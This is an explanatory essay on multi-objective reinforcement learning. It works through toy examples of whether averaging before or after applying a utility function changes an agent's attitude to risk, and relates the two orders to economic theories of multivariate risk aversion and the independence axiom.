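# Does the Order of Averaging and Combining Rewards Change How Risky an Agent Is?

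## What are the two orders of averaging and combining rewards?

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents with several goals. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a language model, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for its actions, and learns by trial and error to collect more. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A policy can be deterministic, with one fixed action for each situation, or randomised, with a probability for each of several actions. A run is one pass through the task, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in a run, often with later rewards discounted.

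Many tasks have several objectives, each with its own reward. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a water reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, where the operators want to generate power, keep farms irrigated and avoid floods. The return is then a vector, G, with one total per objective. An agent that collects 9 units of reward on one objective and 1 on another has the return (9, 1).

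The same policy can produce different returns on different runs because the environment is unpredictable or the policy is randomised. The expectation E[G] is the average of the possible returns, weighted by their probabilities and calculated separately for each objective. For example, a coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9) has the expectation (5, 5).

Vectors have no natural ranking. For example, (9, 1) is better than (4, 4) on the first objective but worse on the second, and the scores alone don't determine which is better overall. The agent needs a utility function u, which turns a vector of objective scores into one number. The simplest is a weighted sum, but many sensible preferences can't be written as one. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*, Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2018) imagine a cook with limited time to gather fish and firewood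 for a feast. Grilling one fish takes two units of wood, so the utility is the smaller of the number of fish and half the units of wood, rounded down. Extra fish are worth nothing without the wood to grill them, and no choice of weights can express that.

### Attitudes to risk

Economists and philosophers describe a person's attitude to risk by comparing gambles with sure results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) defines a person as risk-averse in money if they prefer a certain sum to any gamble that pays the same sum on average. A risk-seeking person prefers the gamble, and a risk-neutral person is indifferent.

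Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, ties these attitudes to the shape of u. It values a gamble by averaging the utilities of its possible outcomes. Suppose a coin flip pays 0 or 100, and u is the square root. The two utilities are 0 and 10, which average 5, while a certain 50 has a utility of about 7.1, so the person takes the certain 50. The square root is concave, meaning that each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. With a convex function such as the square, where each extra unit adds more, the coin flip averages 5,000 against 2,500 for the certain 50, so the person gambles. Liu and Koenig (2012), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, call the two types "insurance holders" and "lottery players". A linear u makes the person risk-neutral.

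This connection between the curve and the attitude assumes that the person applies u to each outcome and then averages the results. An agent with several objectives can instead average each objective's reward first and then apply u to the averages.

### Combining first or averaging first

The agent can combine the objectives of each run into a single score and then average the scores. This is expected scalarised returns, or ESR:

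maximise E[u(G)].

Or it can average each objective over the possible runs and then combine the averages. This is scalarised expected returns, or SER:

maximise u(E[G]).

Scalarising turns a vector into a single number. The names are easy to mix up because they list the steps in reverse order. In "expected scalarised returns", the scalarising happens first and the averaging second.

If u is a weighted sum, the order makes no difference, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

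E[w₁G₁ + w₂G₂] = w₁E[G₁] + w₂E[G₂].

The left side is ESR and the right side is SER. When u is linear, both give every policy the same score, so the same policy is best under either. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) point out in *AETDICE* that the problem then reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. The designer multiplies each reward by its weight, adds up the results, and trains the agent on the total as a single reward. With a nonlinear u, the equation can fail, and the designer then has to choose which side to maximise.

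### Three actions and a coin flip

Kim and colleagues show how far apart the answers can be with a task of only two steps. The first step offers no choice and pays nothing. At the second the agent takes one of three actions, with these returns:

- action 1: (9, 1)
- action 2: (4, 4)
- action 3: (1, 9)

The utility function is u(G) = log G₁ + log G₂, known as Nash social welfare. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so the utilities of the three returns are log 9, log 16 and log 9. The function favors balanced returns, so (4, 4) has a higher utility than (9, 1) even though its total is lower.

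A weighted sum puts weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second. Action 1 then scores 1 + 8w, action 3 scores 9 − 8w, and action 2 scores 4 for any w. The scores of the two extreme actions, 1 and 3, always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and the balanced action 2 is never the best choice. The agent picks the extreme action that favors the more heavily weighted objective. At equal weights, the extreme actions tie at 5, and any random mixture of them is just as good.

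Under ESR with the logarithmic utility, the agent can judge each action on its own. Action 2 has a utility of log 16 (about 2.77), and the others have a utility of log 9 (about 2.20). A randomised policy scores an average of these utilities, which cannot exceed the largest, so the best policy is to take action 2 every time.

SER needs a different calculation, because the utility now depends on the whole policy. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of the three actions. The average returns on the two objectives are

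9p₁ + 4p₂ + p₃ and p₁ + 4p₂ + 9p₃,

and the agent has to maximise the sum of their logarithms, which means maximising their product. The two averages add up to 10 − 2p₂. For a given sum, a product is largest when its factors are equal, so the agent should never take action 2 and should split its choices evenly between the extremes. Both averages are then 5, and the utility is log 25 (about 3.22).

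| Policy | Average return | SER: u(E[G]) | ESR: E[u(G)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | (9, 1) | log 9 | log 9 |
| Always action 2 | (4, 4) | **log 16** | **log 16** |
| Always action 3 | (1, 9) | log 9 | log 9 |
| Coin flip between 1 and 3 | (5, 5) | **log 25** | log 9 |

The two columns match for the three deterministic policies because each has only one possible return here. They differ only for the coin flip. Each run of that policy returns (9, 1) or (1, 9), never (5, 5), and both returns have a utility of log 9, so its ESR score is log 9. Its SER score is the utility of its average return, (5, 5), which is the same score a guaranteed (5, 5) would get. Whether this is a mistake or what the user wants depends on how the policy is used, for instance whether it runs once or many times.

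Under SER, the coin-flip policy beats every deterministic one. This is also unusual, because in ordinary reinforcement learning at least one deterministic policy is always optimal.

Kim and colleagues then change the first step's reward from nothing to (2, 0). The possible returns become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), with products of 11, 24 and 27, so an agent maximising ESR switches from action 2 to action 3. The three actions still give the same rewards as before, but because u is curved, the amount already received affects how much each further unit is worth. The best SER policy also changes. By the same reasoning as before, the agent should take action 1 with probability 3/8 and action 3 with probability 5/8, which brings both averages to 6. With a weighted sum, the choice would stay the same, because the extra 2 units add the same amount to every action's score.

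### The names, and a third place for the utility function

The abbreviations SER, for "scalarization of the expected return", and ESR, for "expectation of the scalarized return", go back to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* by Roijers and colleagues (2013). They described SER as standard in the literature and knew of no work that used ESR on multi-objective Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical model of such tasks.

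Their own example has a deterministic policy and a random environment. The utility is the product of the two objectives. One action leads with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of (3, 0) at every step from then on, or to a state that gives (0, 3). The other action always leads to a state that gives (1, 1). Under SER, the first action is better because its average reward is 1.5 times as high on both objectives, which makes its utility 2.25 times as high. Under ESR, its utility is zero because one objective gets no reward in every run. So randomness in the environment alone can make the two orders disagree.

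Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé introduced the current forms of the names, "scalarised expected returns" (SER) and "expected scalarised returns" (ESR), and proposed what was, to their knowledge, the first learning method for ESR in these problems. In their cook example, a policy that gathers only fish with probability one half and only wood otherwise does well under SER, because on average it brings in a fair amount of both. It scores zero under ESR, because on any given evening the cook lacks either fish or the wood to grill it.

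Later work generalises SER and ESR. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) treats the expectation as one of several ways to reduce an uncertain quantity to a single number. Any of them can be applied before or after combining the objectives, and SER and ESR are the two orders for the expectation. Kim and colleagues allow a nonlinear function of each run's return and another of the resulting averages.

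A third method is to apply the utility function u to the reward vector at every time step and add up the results. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, call this "returns of scalarised rewards". It suits harms that happen in an instant. Their example is a car hitting things, where the risk of injury rises faster than the force of the impact, so many light bumps do not add up to one heavy crash. The method would not work for the cook, who gathers either a fish or some wood at each step but never both, so every step would have a utility of zero even if the dinner was good. This method agrees with SER and ESR when u is a weighted sum, but all three can favour different policies when u is nonlinear.

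### Is one order more cautious?

In the three-action task, the agent that combines first takes the safe, balanced action, and the agent that averages first takes a gamble. One task does not establish a general rule, but a commenter on Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert's LessWrong post *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important in AI Safety Research* (2021) proposed one for a closely related choice. That choice is between transforming the rewards themselves and transforming Q values, which are an agent's estimates of the future return to expect from each action. The commenter argued that transforming the rewards is "more risk-averse" because the transformation can magnify bad outcomes before they are averaged away.

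But a different utility function can reverse the result. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, use u = x₁² + x₂² and two lotteries. The steadier one returns (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The long shot returns (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1, and its average is lower on both objectives. An agent that averages first chooses the steadier lottery, because its average return has a utility of 18 compared with 12.02 for the long shot, while an agent that combines first chooses the long shot, because its expected utility is 19.4 compared with 19.

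Combining rewards before averaging them led to the safer choice in one case and the riskier choice in the other. Does the order itself make an agent bolder or more cautious?

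## When does the order change the choice, and which choice is riskier?

Which choice is riskier depends on the curvature of the utility function, and a standard result about averages, Jensen's inequality, makes this precise.

### Jensen's inequality

If u is concave, then for any random return G the average of u's values cannot exceed u's value at the average:

E[u(G)] ≤ u(E[G]).

According to Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs*, when utility is concave in money, a gamble's expected utility is never higher than the utility of its average payout. With several objectives, a policy's ESR score is its expected utility, and its SER score is the utility of its average returns. The ESR score is therefore never higher than the SER score if u is concave, and never lower if u is convex.

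In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) chose ESR because of this gap. Their objectives are the rewards of different users, and their main utility function is the geometric mean, which for two users is √(G₁G₂). They wanted to rule out policies that treat someone unfairly in every run, which can still score well under SER if the unfairness evens out on average.

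The order changes the choice only when the gap between the two scores differs across policies by enough to overturn the SER ranking. If every policy had the same gap, both orders would rank the policies identically.

This also settles which choice is riskier. Suppose an SER agent prefers policy A, while an ESR agent with the same u prefers policy B. Then

u(E[G_A]) ≥ u(E[G_B]) and E[u(G_B)] ≥ E[u(G_A)].

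Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

u(E[G_A]) − E[u(G_A)] ≥ u(E[G_B]) − E[u(G_B)].

So whenever the agents disagree, the SER agent's policy has the larger gap. If u is concave, the gap is the utility lost to spread in the returns, so the SER agent's choice is riskier. If u is convex, the gap is negative because spread adds utility. The ESR agent's policy gains more from spread, so its choice is riskier. "Riskier" here means that spread has a larger effect on expected utility, and a simpler measure such as variance may rank the policies differently. If u is concave in some regions and convex in others, there is no general answer to which agent's choice is riskier.

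### How large is the gap?

A Taylor expansion gives an estimate. Write m for the average return E[G], uᵢ for the slope of u in objective i, and uᵢⱼ for its second derivatives, all calculated at m. For returns close to m,

u(G) ≈ u(m) + Σᵢ uᵢ(Gᵢ − mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼ(Gᵢ − mᵢ)(Gⱼ − mⱼ).

Now average both sides. The slope terms disappear, because deviations from an average themselves average to zero. The average product of two deviations is their covariance, which is positive when two objectives tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. An objective's covariance with itself is its variance. This leaves

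E[u(G)] ≈ u(m) + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼ Cov(Gᵢ, Gⱼ).

With two objectives, the correction is

½[u₁₁Var(G₁) + u₂₂Var(G₂) + 2u₁₂Cov(G₁, G₂)].

Eeckhoudt, Pagani and Peluso (2017) use the same expression in *Bidimensional Risk Aversion* to test whether a person dislikes a small risk on two goods at once. If the expression is negative, the person dislikes the risk.

The formula is exact when u is quadratic, as it is for the two lotteries from Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues in the previous section. Their utility function was x₁² + x₂², so u₁₁ and u₂₂ are both 2, u₁₂ is zero, and the ESR score is the SER score plus the two variances. The steadier lottery has variances of 1 and 0, which raise its score from 18 to 19. The long shot has variances of 7.29 and 0.09, which raise its score from 12.02 to 19.4, slightly above the steadier lottery's.

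An SER agent's score is only the term u(m). It is therefore indifferent between a sure (5, 5) and any gamble that averages (5, 5), however widely the results vary and whatever the shape of u. It can still end up with a gamble, as in the three-action task, where it mixed the extreme actions only because this improved the averages.

An ESR agent with a concave u scores lower as returns spread out, so it will accept a lower average return to reduce the spread. With a convex u, it gains from spread and will give up some of the average to get more. Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2022), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe ESR as "naturally risk-aware". This is more accurate than "risk-averse" because the agent takes spread into account but may prefer more of it.

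The estimate can be far off for large gambles. The coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9) has a variance of 16 on each objective. With the sum of logs, the formula gives it an ESR score of about 2.58, but the true score is log 9, or about 2.20.

It is possible to make an agent that averages first sensitive to some kinds of spread. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, study both orders as models of human choice. They call combining first "first-aggregation-then-expectation" and averaging first "first-expectation-then-aggregation". Their version of averaging first is more general than SER, because each objective can pass through its own curve before the averaging:

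v(E[u₁(G₁)], E[u₂(G₂)]).

Here u₁ and u₂ are functions, one for each objective, and SER is the case where both are straight lines. Suppose instead that both are square roots, and an objective is equally likely to be 1 or 9. The roots average 2, while the root of a sure 5 is about 2.24, so the agent prefers the sure 5. It now dislikes spread within each objective but still ignores whether the objectives rise and fall together.

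### The same ranking with three attitudes to risk

SER uses u only to rank average returns, so squaring a positive u or taking its logarithm never changes what an SER agent does. ESR averages the values of u, so the distances between them matter. Likewise, in Ke and Zhang's uniqueness results, any increasing transformation of the outer function v leaves the preferences unchanged, but a function inside the expectation can only be rescaled and shifted by a constant.

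An agent can choose a sure (5, 5) or an even gamble between (1, 1) and (9, 9). Its utility function could be the product of the objectives, the square root of that product, or the sum of the objectives' logarithms. All three increase with the product, so they rank sure outcomes identically.

| Utility function | Sure (5, 5) | ESR score of the gamble | ESR choice | SER choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
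| x·y | 25 | 41 | gamble | indifferent |
| √(x·y) | 5 | 5 | indifferent | indifferent |
| log x + log y | log 25 | log 9 | sure (5, 5) | indifferent |

The gamble averages (5, 5), so all three SER agents are indifferent. The three ESR agents each do something different, even though they would agree on every choice between sure outcomes.

The square root leads to indifference here, even though √(xy) is concave, because x and y are equal in every outcome of this gamble, and √(xy) is then simply x, which is a straight line. In a gamble between (9, 1) and (1, 9), x and y differ. Both outcomes have a utility of 3, so the agent prefers the sure (5, 5), which has a utility of 5.

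An agent described as maximising "Nash social welfare" may be maximising either of two functions. Fan and colleagues use the name for the geometric mean, while Kim and colleagues, whose three-action task opened this comparison, use it for the sum of logarithms. Both functions lead to the same choices under SER, but under ESR they describe agents with different attitudes to risk.

### When objectives rise and fall together

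The ESR agent that maximises the product took the gamble between (1, 1) and (9, 9), but it would turn down the one between (9, 1) and (1, 9), which scores 9 against 25 for the sure outcome. Each objective is equally likely to be 1 or 9 in both gambles, but the covariance is 16 in the first and −16 in the second. The expected product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the first gamble scores 25 + 16 = 41 and the second scores 25 − 16 = 9.

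The effect is easiest to see with a minimum rule, where the utility is the lower of the two objectives. This rule suits objectives that are useless without each other, like the cook's fish and firewood. An even gamble between (1, 0) and (0, 1) always has a utility of 0, so its ESR score is 0. An even gamble between (1, 1) and (0, 0) has a utility of 1 half the time, so its ESR score is ½, and ESR prefers it. SER scores both gambles ½ because both average (½, ½). If either objective alone were enough, the right rule would be the maximum. The ESR scores would then be 1 and ½, and ESR would prefer the first gamble.

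Economists call a preference for spreading losses out "correlation aversion". In the example Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger (2006) give in *A Good Sign for Multivariate Risk Taking*, a correlation-averse person would rather face an even chance of losing some wealth or losing some health than an even chance of losing both or neither. They prove that, for someone who maximises expected utility, this preference is equivalent to u₁₂ being zero or negative everywhere. A negative u₁₂ means that losing money hurts more when health is poor, so it is better for the financial loss to come when health is good.

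They don't claim that correlation aversion is the rational attitude. Money may be worth less to someone who is ill because they can't enjoy it, or more because it can pay for better care. The evidence they cite is mixed. Viscusi and Evans first found a positive u₁₂ in data on workplace injuries, but found it was almost always negative when they looked only at minor injuries.

Ke and Zhang consider a gamble in which (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are equally likely, so the two quantities are independent. Someone might prefer this gamble both to one where the quantities always match and to one where they never do, but neither order can express that preference. An ESR agent can't prefer the independent gamble to both of the others, because it is an even mixture of them and its score is halfway between theirs. An SER agent is indifferent among all three.

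### Targets and thresholds

Many real objectives have a target. Hayes, Reymond and colleagues give the example of investment bankers before the 2008 crash, who had guaranteed base salaries but bonuses that depended on their returns. A banker who was losing money could earn a bonus only by taking larger and larger risks to recover the losses.

An ESR agent with a target can behave the same way. Suppose its utility is 1 if its total reaches 10 and 0 otherwise. It has 4 units and one action left, and can take either a sure 3 or a gamble that pays 8 with probability ¼ and nothing otherwise. The gamble pays less on average and is more variable, but the agent takes it because only the gamble can bring the total to 10. With 8 units and the same choice, the same agent would take the sure 3, because that guarantees it reaches the target.

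The cook's rule has small thresholds of this kind, because grilling a fish takes two units of wood. With plenty of fish, one unit of wood is worth nothing, while a coin flip between no wood and two units is worth half a grilled fish on average. An ESR agent would take the coin flip, even though the minimum rule favors balance and steadiness on a larger scale.

An SER agent applies the target to the average. In the example with 4 units, its two options average 7 and 6, both short of the target of 10, so it is indifferent between them. It also treats the target as met if the average meets it, even when individual runs do not. A policy that returns 0 in half its runs and 20 in the other half averages 10, so it gets the full score despite missing the target half the time. This is a serious flaw if the target is a safety requirement that every run has to meet.

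The covariance formula doesn't work when u has a hard threshold. The second derivatives of u are zero on either side of the step and undefined at it, so the formula doesn't capture the step, which is the one feature of u that determines the agent's behavior.

### Risk over several goods

Economists encountered these problems well before reinforcement learning researchers did. When outcomes differ only in money, everyone who prefers more to less ranks sure outcomes the same way, so differences in how people gamble reflect their attitudes to risk. When outcomes involve several goods, people also differ in their tastes, which are easy to confuse with their attitudes to risk.

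*Changing Income in an Uncertain Environment* (Mirman and Santugini, 2013) retells an example from *Risk aversion with many commodities* (Kihlstrom and Mirman, 1974). Two people choose between a sure bundle of goods, A, and a gamble that gives either A or another bundle, B. The first person prefers A and takes the sure bundle, while the second prefers B and takes the gamble. The first person may look more cautious, but they choose differently only because they prefer different bundles.

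Kihlstrom and Mirman solved this by comparing risk aversion only between people who rank sure outcomes the same way. One such person is more risk-averse than another if their utility function is a concave transformation of the other's. The product, root and log functions all rank sure outcomes the same way. The root is a concave function of the product, and the sum of logs is a concave function of the root, so the three agents are increasingly risk-averse in that order.

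Jensen's inequality shows why the comparison works. Suppose an agent with utility u prefers a sure outcome s to a gamble G, so E[u(G)] ≤ u(s). If φ is increasing and concave, then

E[φ(u(G))] ≤ φ(E[u(G)]) ≤ φ(u(s)),

so an agent with utility φ(u) prefers s too.

Eeckhoudt, Pagani and Peluso estimate the size of such differences. Their agent starts with 100 units of one good and 5 of another, and faces a coin flip that either adds 1 to the first and takes 0.3 from the second, or takes 1 from the first and adds 0.3 to the second. With the root utility, the agent would give up about 0.12 units of the first good to avoid the risk. With the logarithm of the root, which leads to the same choices as the sum of logs, it would give up about 0.19. With −2(xy)^(−1/4), a still more concave transformation, it would give up about 0.22. An SER agent would give up nothing in any of the three cases.

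In *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, Richard (1975) defined a type of risk aversion that exists only when there is more than one good. Later economists called it correlation aversion. An additive utility function, such as a sum of logs, doesn't have it because its cross-derivative u₁₂ is zero.

*Multivariate utility maximization with proportional transaction costs* (2008) points out that Richard's definition of risk aversion is equivalent to concavity with one good but not with several, because Richard's requires every second derivative to be zero or negative. The root is concave, but its u₁₂ is positive. An ESR agent that maximises it would therefore turn down many gambles in favour of their averages, yet prefer its rewards to be high together or low together. Anyone who calls this agent "risk-averse" needs to say which definition they mean.

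### What sure choices leave out

Decision analysts distinguish taste from risk with two functions. In Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, a value function describes preferences among sure outcomes, and a utility function describes preferences among gambles. ESR needs a utility function, while SER needs only a value function because it treats each gamble as if it were its average.

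Aumann (2016), in *A Conceptual Foundation for the Theory of Risk Aversion*, uses the two functions to argue that Richard's risk aversion is the ordinary kind, measured on the right scale. When a person's value function is a sum with one term per good, Aumann calls the person risk-averse if their utility is concave in that value. By this definition, an ESR agent that maximises log x + log y is risk-neutral, because its utility and its value are the same function. It turns down the gamble between (1, 1) and (9, 9) because extra units are worth less and less to it, which Aumann does not count as a dislike of risk. The agent makes the same choices under either description, but "risk-averse" can mean averse to spread in the rewards or averse to spread in their value, and the log agent is averse only to spread in the rewards.

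Even a very simple value function for sure outcomes does not determine an agent's attitude to risk. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy*, considers someone who values a sure outcome (x, y) at ½x + ½y. A coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is worth ½ however it lands, the same as a sure (½, ½). But if x and y are the payoffs of two groups, a planner may still care that one group gets everything and the other nothing. Whitmeyer's theory allows a rule that averages the worst possible result on each objective. This rule agrees with ½x + ½y on every sure outcome, but it values the coin flip at 0 because the worst result on each objective is 0.

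A designer who asks a user only about sure outcomes, such as whether (4, 4) is better than (9, 1), can't tell which ESR agent the user wants, so some questions have to involve gambles. Keeney (1973), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, looked for conditions that make such questions easier to ask. The main one, utility independence, holds when a person's preferences among gambles on one objective don't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. The designer can then ask about gambles on that objective without repeating the questions at every level of the others. A target for the total of several objectives breaks this condition, because the other objectives determine how far the agent is from the target.

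A designer can find out whether a user's utility is the product, the root or the sum of logs by asking one question. Given a sure (5, 5) and a gamble that gives (9, 9) with probability p and (1, 1) otherwise, what value of p would make the two equally good? The answer is 0.3 for the product, 0.5 for the root and about 0.73 for the sum of logs. For an SER agent it is 0.5 with all three functions, because the gamble then averages (5, 5).

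## Is it rational to apply a utility function to averages?

An ESR agent follows expected utility theory, but an SER agent with a nonlinear u generally does not, because it violates the theory's independence axiom. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether a rational agent has to obey that axiom.

### How the axioms lead to ESR

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms chooses as if maximising the average of some utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the axioms, which in plain words are:

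- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a chance of A is at least as good as the same chance of B, provided that the agent gets the same thing, C, when the chance doesn't come off. The reverse also holds.

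When an agent has several objectives, the outcomes of its gambles are return vectors. Suppose a task's best return is (9, 9) and its worst is (1, 1). By continuity, every other return is exactly as good as some gamble between these two. Let u be the probability of (9, 9) in that gamble. For an agent that values returns by the sum of their logarithms, (9, 1) is as good as a 50% chance of (9, 9), and (4, 4) is as good as about a 63% chance.

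By independence, the agent can replace each possible return in any gamble with its matching gamble, and the result is exactly as good as the original. The only possible outcomes are then (9, 9) and (1, 1), and the probability of (9, 9) is the average of u over the original returns, or E[u(G)]. A higher chance of the best return is better, so the agent ranks gambles by E[u(G)], which is ESR. For example, a coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9) becomes a 50% chance of (9, 9), so it is worse than (4, 4), whose matching gamble has a higher chance of (9, 9).

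The axioms don't determine the shape of u, so they permit both cautious and reckless ESR agents. The argument also assumes that the return vector describes everything about a run that matters to the agent.

### How SER breaks independence

An SER agent gives every policy a number, so its preferences are complete and transitive. If u is continuous, they also satisfy continuity. But they can violate independence, which the essay *On The Independence Axiom* calls the only controversial one of the four axioms.

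The three-action task shows how it fails. With the sum of logs, the agent is indifferent between a sure (9, 1) and a sure (1, 9), because both score log 9. Now mix each of them, half and half, with (1, 9):

- (9, 1) becomes a coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9).
- (1, 9) stays a sure (1, 9), because both halves are the same.

By independence, the agent should also be indifferent between these. But under SER the coin flip scores log 25, so the agent strictly prefers it.

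A different u can produce the opposite preference. With u = x² + y², the two sure returns both score 82 and the coin flip scores 50, so the agent strictly avoids the coin flip. SER avoids this problem only when u ranks averages in the same order as some weighted sum, as the exponential of x + y does.

More strangely, the logarithmic agent prefers a sure (4, 4) to a sure (9, 1) or a sure (1, 9), yet it prefers a coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9) to the sure (4, 4). It therefore turns down (4, 4) for a gamble that is certain to give it a result it likes less.

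### Flipping again

Suppose the coin flip selects action 1. If the agent compares its options again before acting, it will prefer a new flip to a sure (9, 1). The same will be true after the next flip, whichever way the coin lands.

Someone could exploit this by offering the agent extra coin flips in exchange for half a unit of each objective per flip. The agent first compares (9, 1), whose product is 9, with an average of (4.5, 4.5), whose product is 20.25, and accepts. The new flip gives it (8.5, 0.5) or (0.5, 8.5), whose product is 4.25. Another flip would average (4, 4), whose product is 16, so it accepts again. It ends up with (8, 0) or (0, 8), having given up a unit of each objective for a coin flip that it had at the start. Decision theorists call this a money pump. An ESR agent would never accept the trade, because the coin flip and its two possible results are all worth log 9 to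 it.

Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* identifies two assumptions behind arguments of this kind. One is reduction, which means that the agent values a plan exactly as it values the gamble the plan amounts to. The other is consequentialism, which in this debate means that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. An agent that satisfies both but violates independence can end up abandoning its own plans. Gul and Lantto's *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (1990) states a general version, which it credits to Hammond. If an agent is consequentialist, and its choices always fit a single continuous ranking of gambles that favours better prospects, then it must maximise expected utility.

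Bradley and Stefánsson also describe how different agents would handle this. A myopic agent does whatever looks best at each moment, so it keeps paying for flips. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. If it foresees that it would never accept the result of a flip, it takes action 2 without flipping and scores log 16 instead of the log 25 it could have had. A resolute agent makes a plan and sticks to it, so it flips once and accepts the result.

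An agent whose policy was fixed in training is resolute in practice, whether or not its designer considered this, because it samples an action and takes it. The problem is more serious for an agent that replans at every step.

### Machina's reply

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) defended agents that violate independence. In its best-known example, a mother has two children and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather flip a coin than simply pick one. After one child wins, the other asks for a new flip, pointing out that their mother prefers a coin flip to just giving the treat to the winner. The mother refuses because the loser has already had a chance.

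The mother's preferences have the same pattern as the SER agent's, and few people would call her confused. Machina's explanation, which amounts to rejecting consequentialism, is that a risk still counts after it has come to nothing. He describes such a risk as "gone in the sense of having been consumed" (quoted by Gul and Lantto), rather than irrelevant.

An SER agent can reason in the same way if its average still includes the outcome that the coin ruled out. If it plans to accept either result, its averages are (5, 5), with a product of 25. If it plans to flip once more when the coin favors action 1, it takes action 1 only a quarter of the time, and its averages are (3, 7), with a product of 21. The second flip lowers the product, so an agent that averages this way has no reason to pay for one.

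### Does the reply succeed?

An agent that remembers its plan and counts the risks it has already taken can't be money-pumped in this way, which answers the charge of inconsistency. It is less clear that these preferences are sensible.

Gul and Lantto accept that past risks might matter, for example because an agent is disappointed to have missed something better. But they argue that if the option the agent first chose is still available, and nothing new is, then choosing it again should be acceptable despite those risks. They call this weak consequentialism. The mother violates it because she could flip the coin again after the first flip but won't consider it. The resolute SER agent also violates it.

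They prove that, under the same background conditions as Hammond's result, weak consequentialism is equivalent to betweenness, which means that an agent that is indifferent between two gambles is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Betweenness is weaker than independence, and some theories that reject expected utility still satisfy it. SER with the sum of logs violates betweenness because it strictly prefers the mixture.

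Betweenness is also equivalent to a condition that matters more in practice for machine learning. Gul and Lantto imagine a commuter with two equally good plans. One is to drive if it rains and bike if it is sunny, and the other is to take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. A plan to drive if it rains and walk if it is sunny should then be just as good, because what the commuter does on a rainy day shouldn't depend on what they would have done on a sunny one. Dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards from its last decisions, relies on this condition.

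An SER agent can't freely combine parts of different optimal plans. Suppose the environment flips a coin before the agent acts. The best action after heads then depends on what the agent would have done after tails. "Action 1 on heads, action 3 on tails" averages (5, 5), and so does the reverse, so both plans are optimal. But taking the heads action from the first plan and the tails action from the second gives "action 1 either way", which scores only log 9.

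It is also unclear how far back the average should go. Suppose a random draw assigned the agent the three-action task, but was equally likely to assign a task that always returns (1, 9). If the agent includes the draw in its average, it should take action 1 every time, which brings the average over both tasks to (5, 5). If it starts counting after the draw, it should flip a coin. In reinforcement learning, the designer settles this by deciding where a run begins, since the utility function doesn't specify it.

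The mother's case is also a poor guide to most tasks. Gul and Lantto note that her preferences seem to come from fairness, because the treat can't be divided, and that such preferences may be less relevant to a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. This seems right for objectives such as speed and safety. The child who lost the coin flip still valued having had a chance at the treat, but a cook who comes home with fish and no firewood gains nothing from having had a chance at firewood.

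Bradley and Stefánsson develop the case where chances matter, starting from Peter Diamond's objection to judging people's welfare by final outcomes alone. They suggest that a 50% chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good, which makes equal chances better than unequal ones. They consider this attitude permissible but not required, and argue that worries about consistency over time don't show that it is impermissible.

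Expected utility theory may even be able to accommodate the attitude if we count the chance as part of the outcome. Getting the treat after a fair coin flip is then a different outcome from getting it because Mom said so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this move risks making the theory trivial. If any difference can make two outcomes distinct, almost no pattern of choices violates the axioms.

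### What each order can express

Giving up independence does allow an agent to have goals that ESR can't represent. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying what an agent should do by which rankings of policies each can produce. It considers whole rankings rather than just the best policy because training often fails to find the best policy, and a useful objective should still rank better attempts above worse ones.

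Two of the 17 are ESR and SER, called "inner" and "outer" multi-objective reinforcement learning because the utility function f is applied inside or outside the average. In both, f can be any function. Neither can always be reduced to ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a single ordinary reward can reproduce a ranking based on average scores only if some weighted sum of the objectives also reproduces it. They compare this result to Harsanyi's theorem about social welfare. Ranking policies by the lower of two average scores fails this test unless the same objective has the lower score under every policy. Skalse and Abate also show that a single ordinary reward can't reproduce the rankings of a risk-averse ESR agent.

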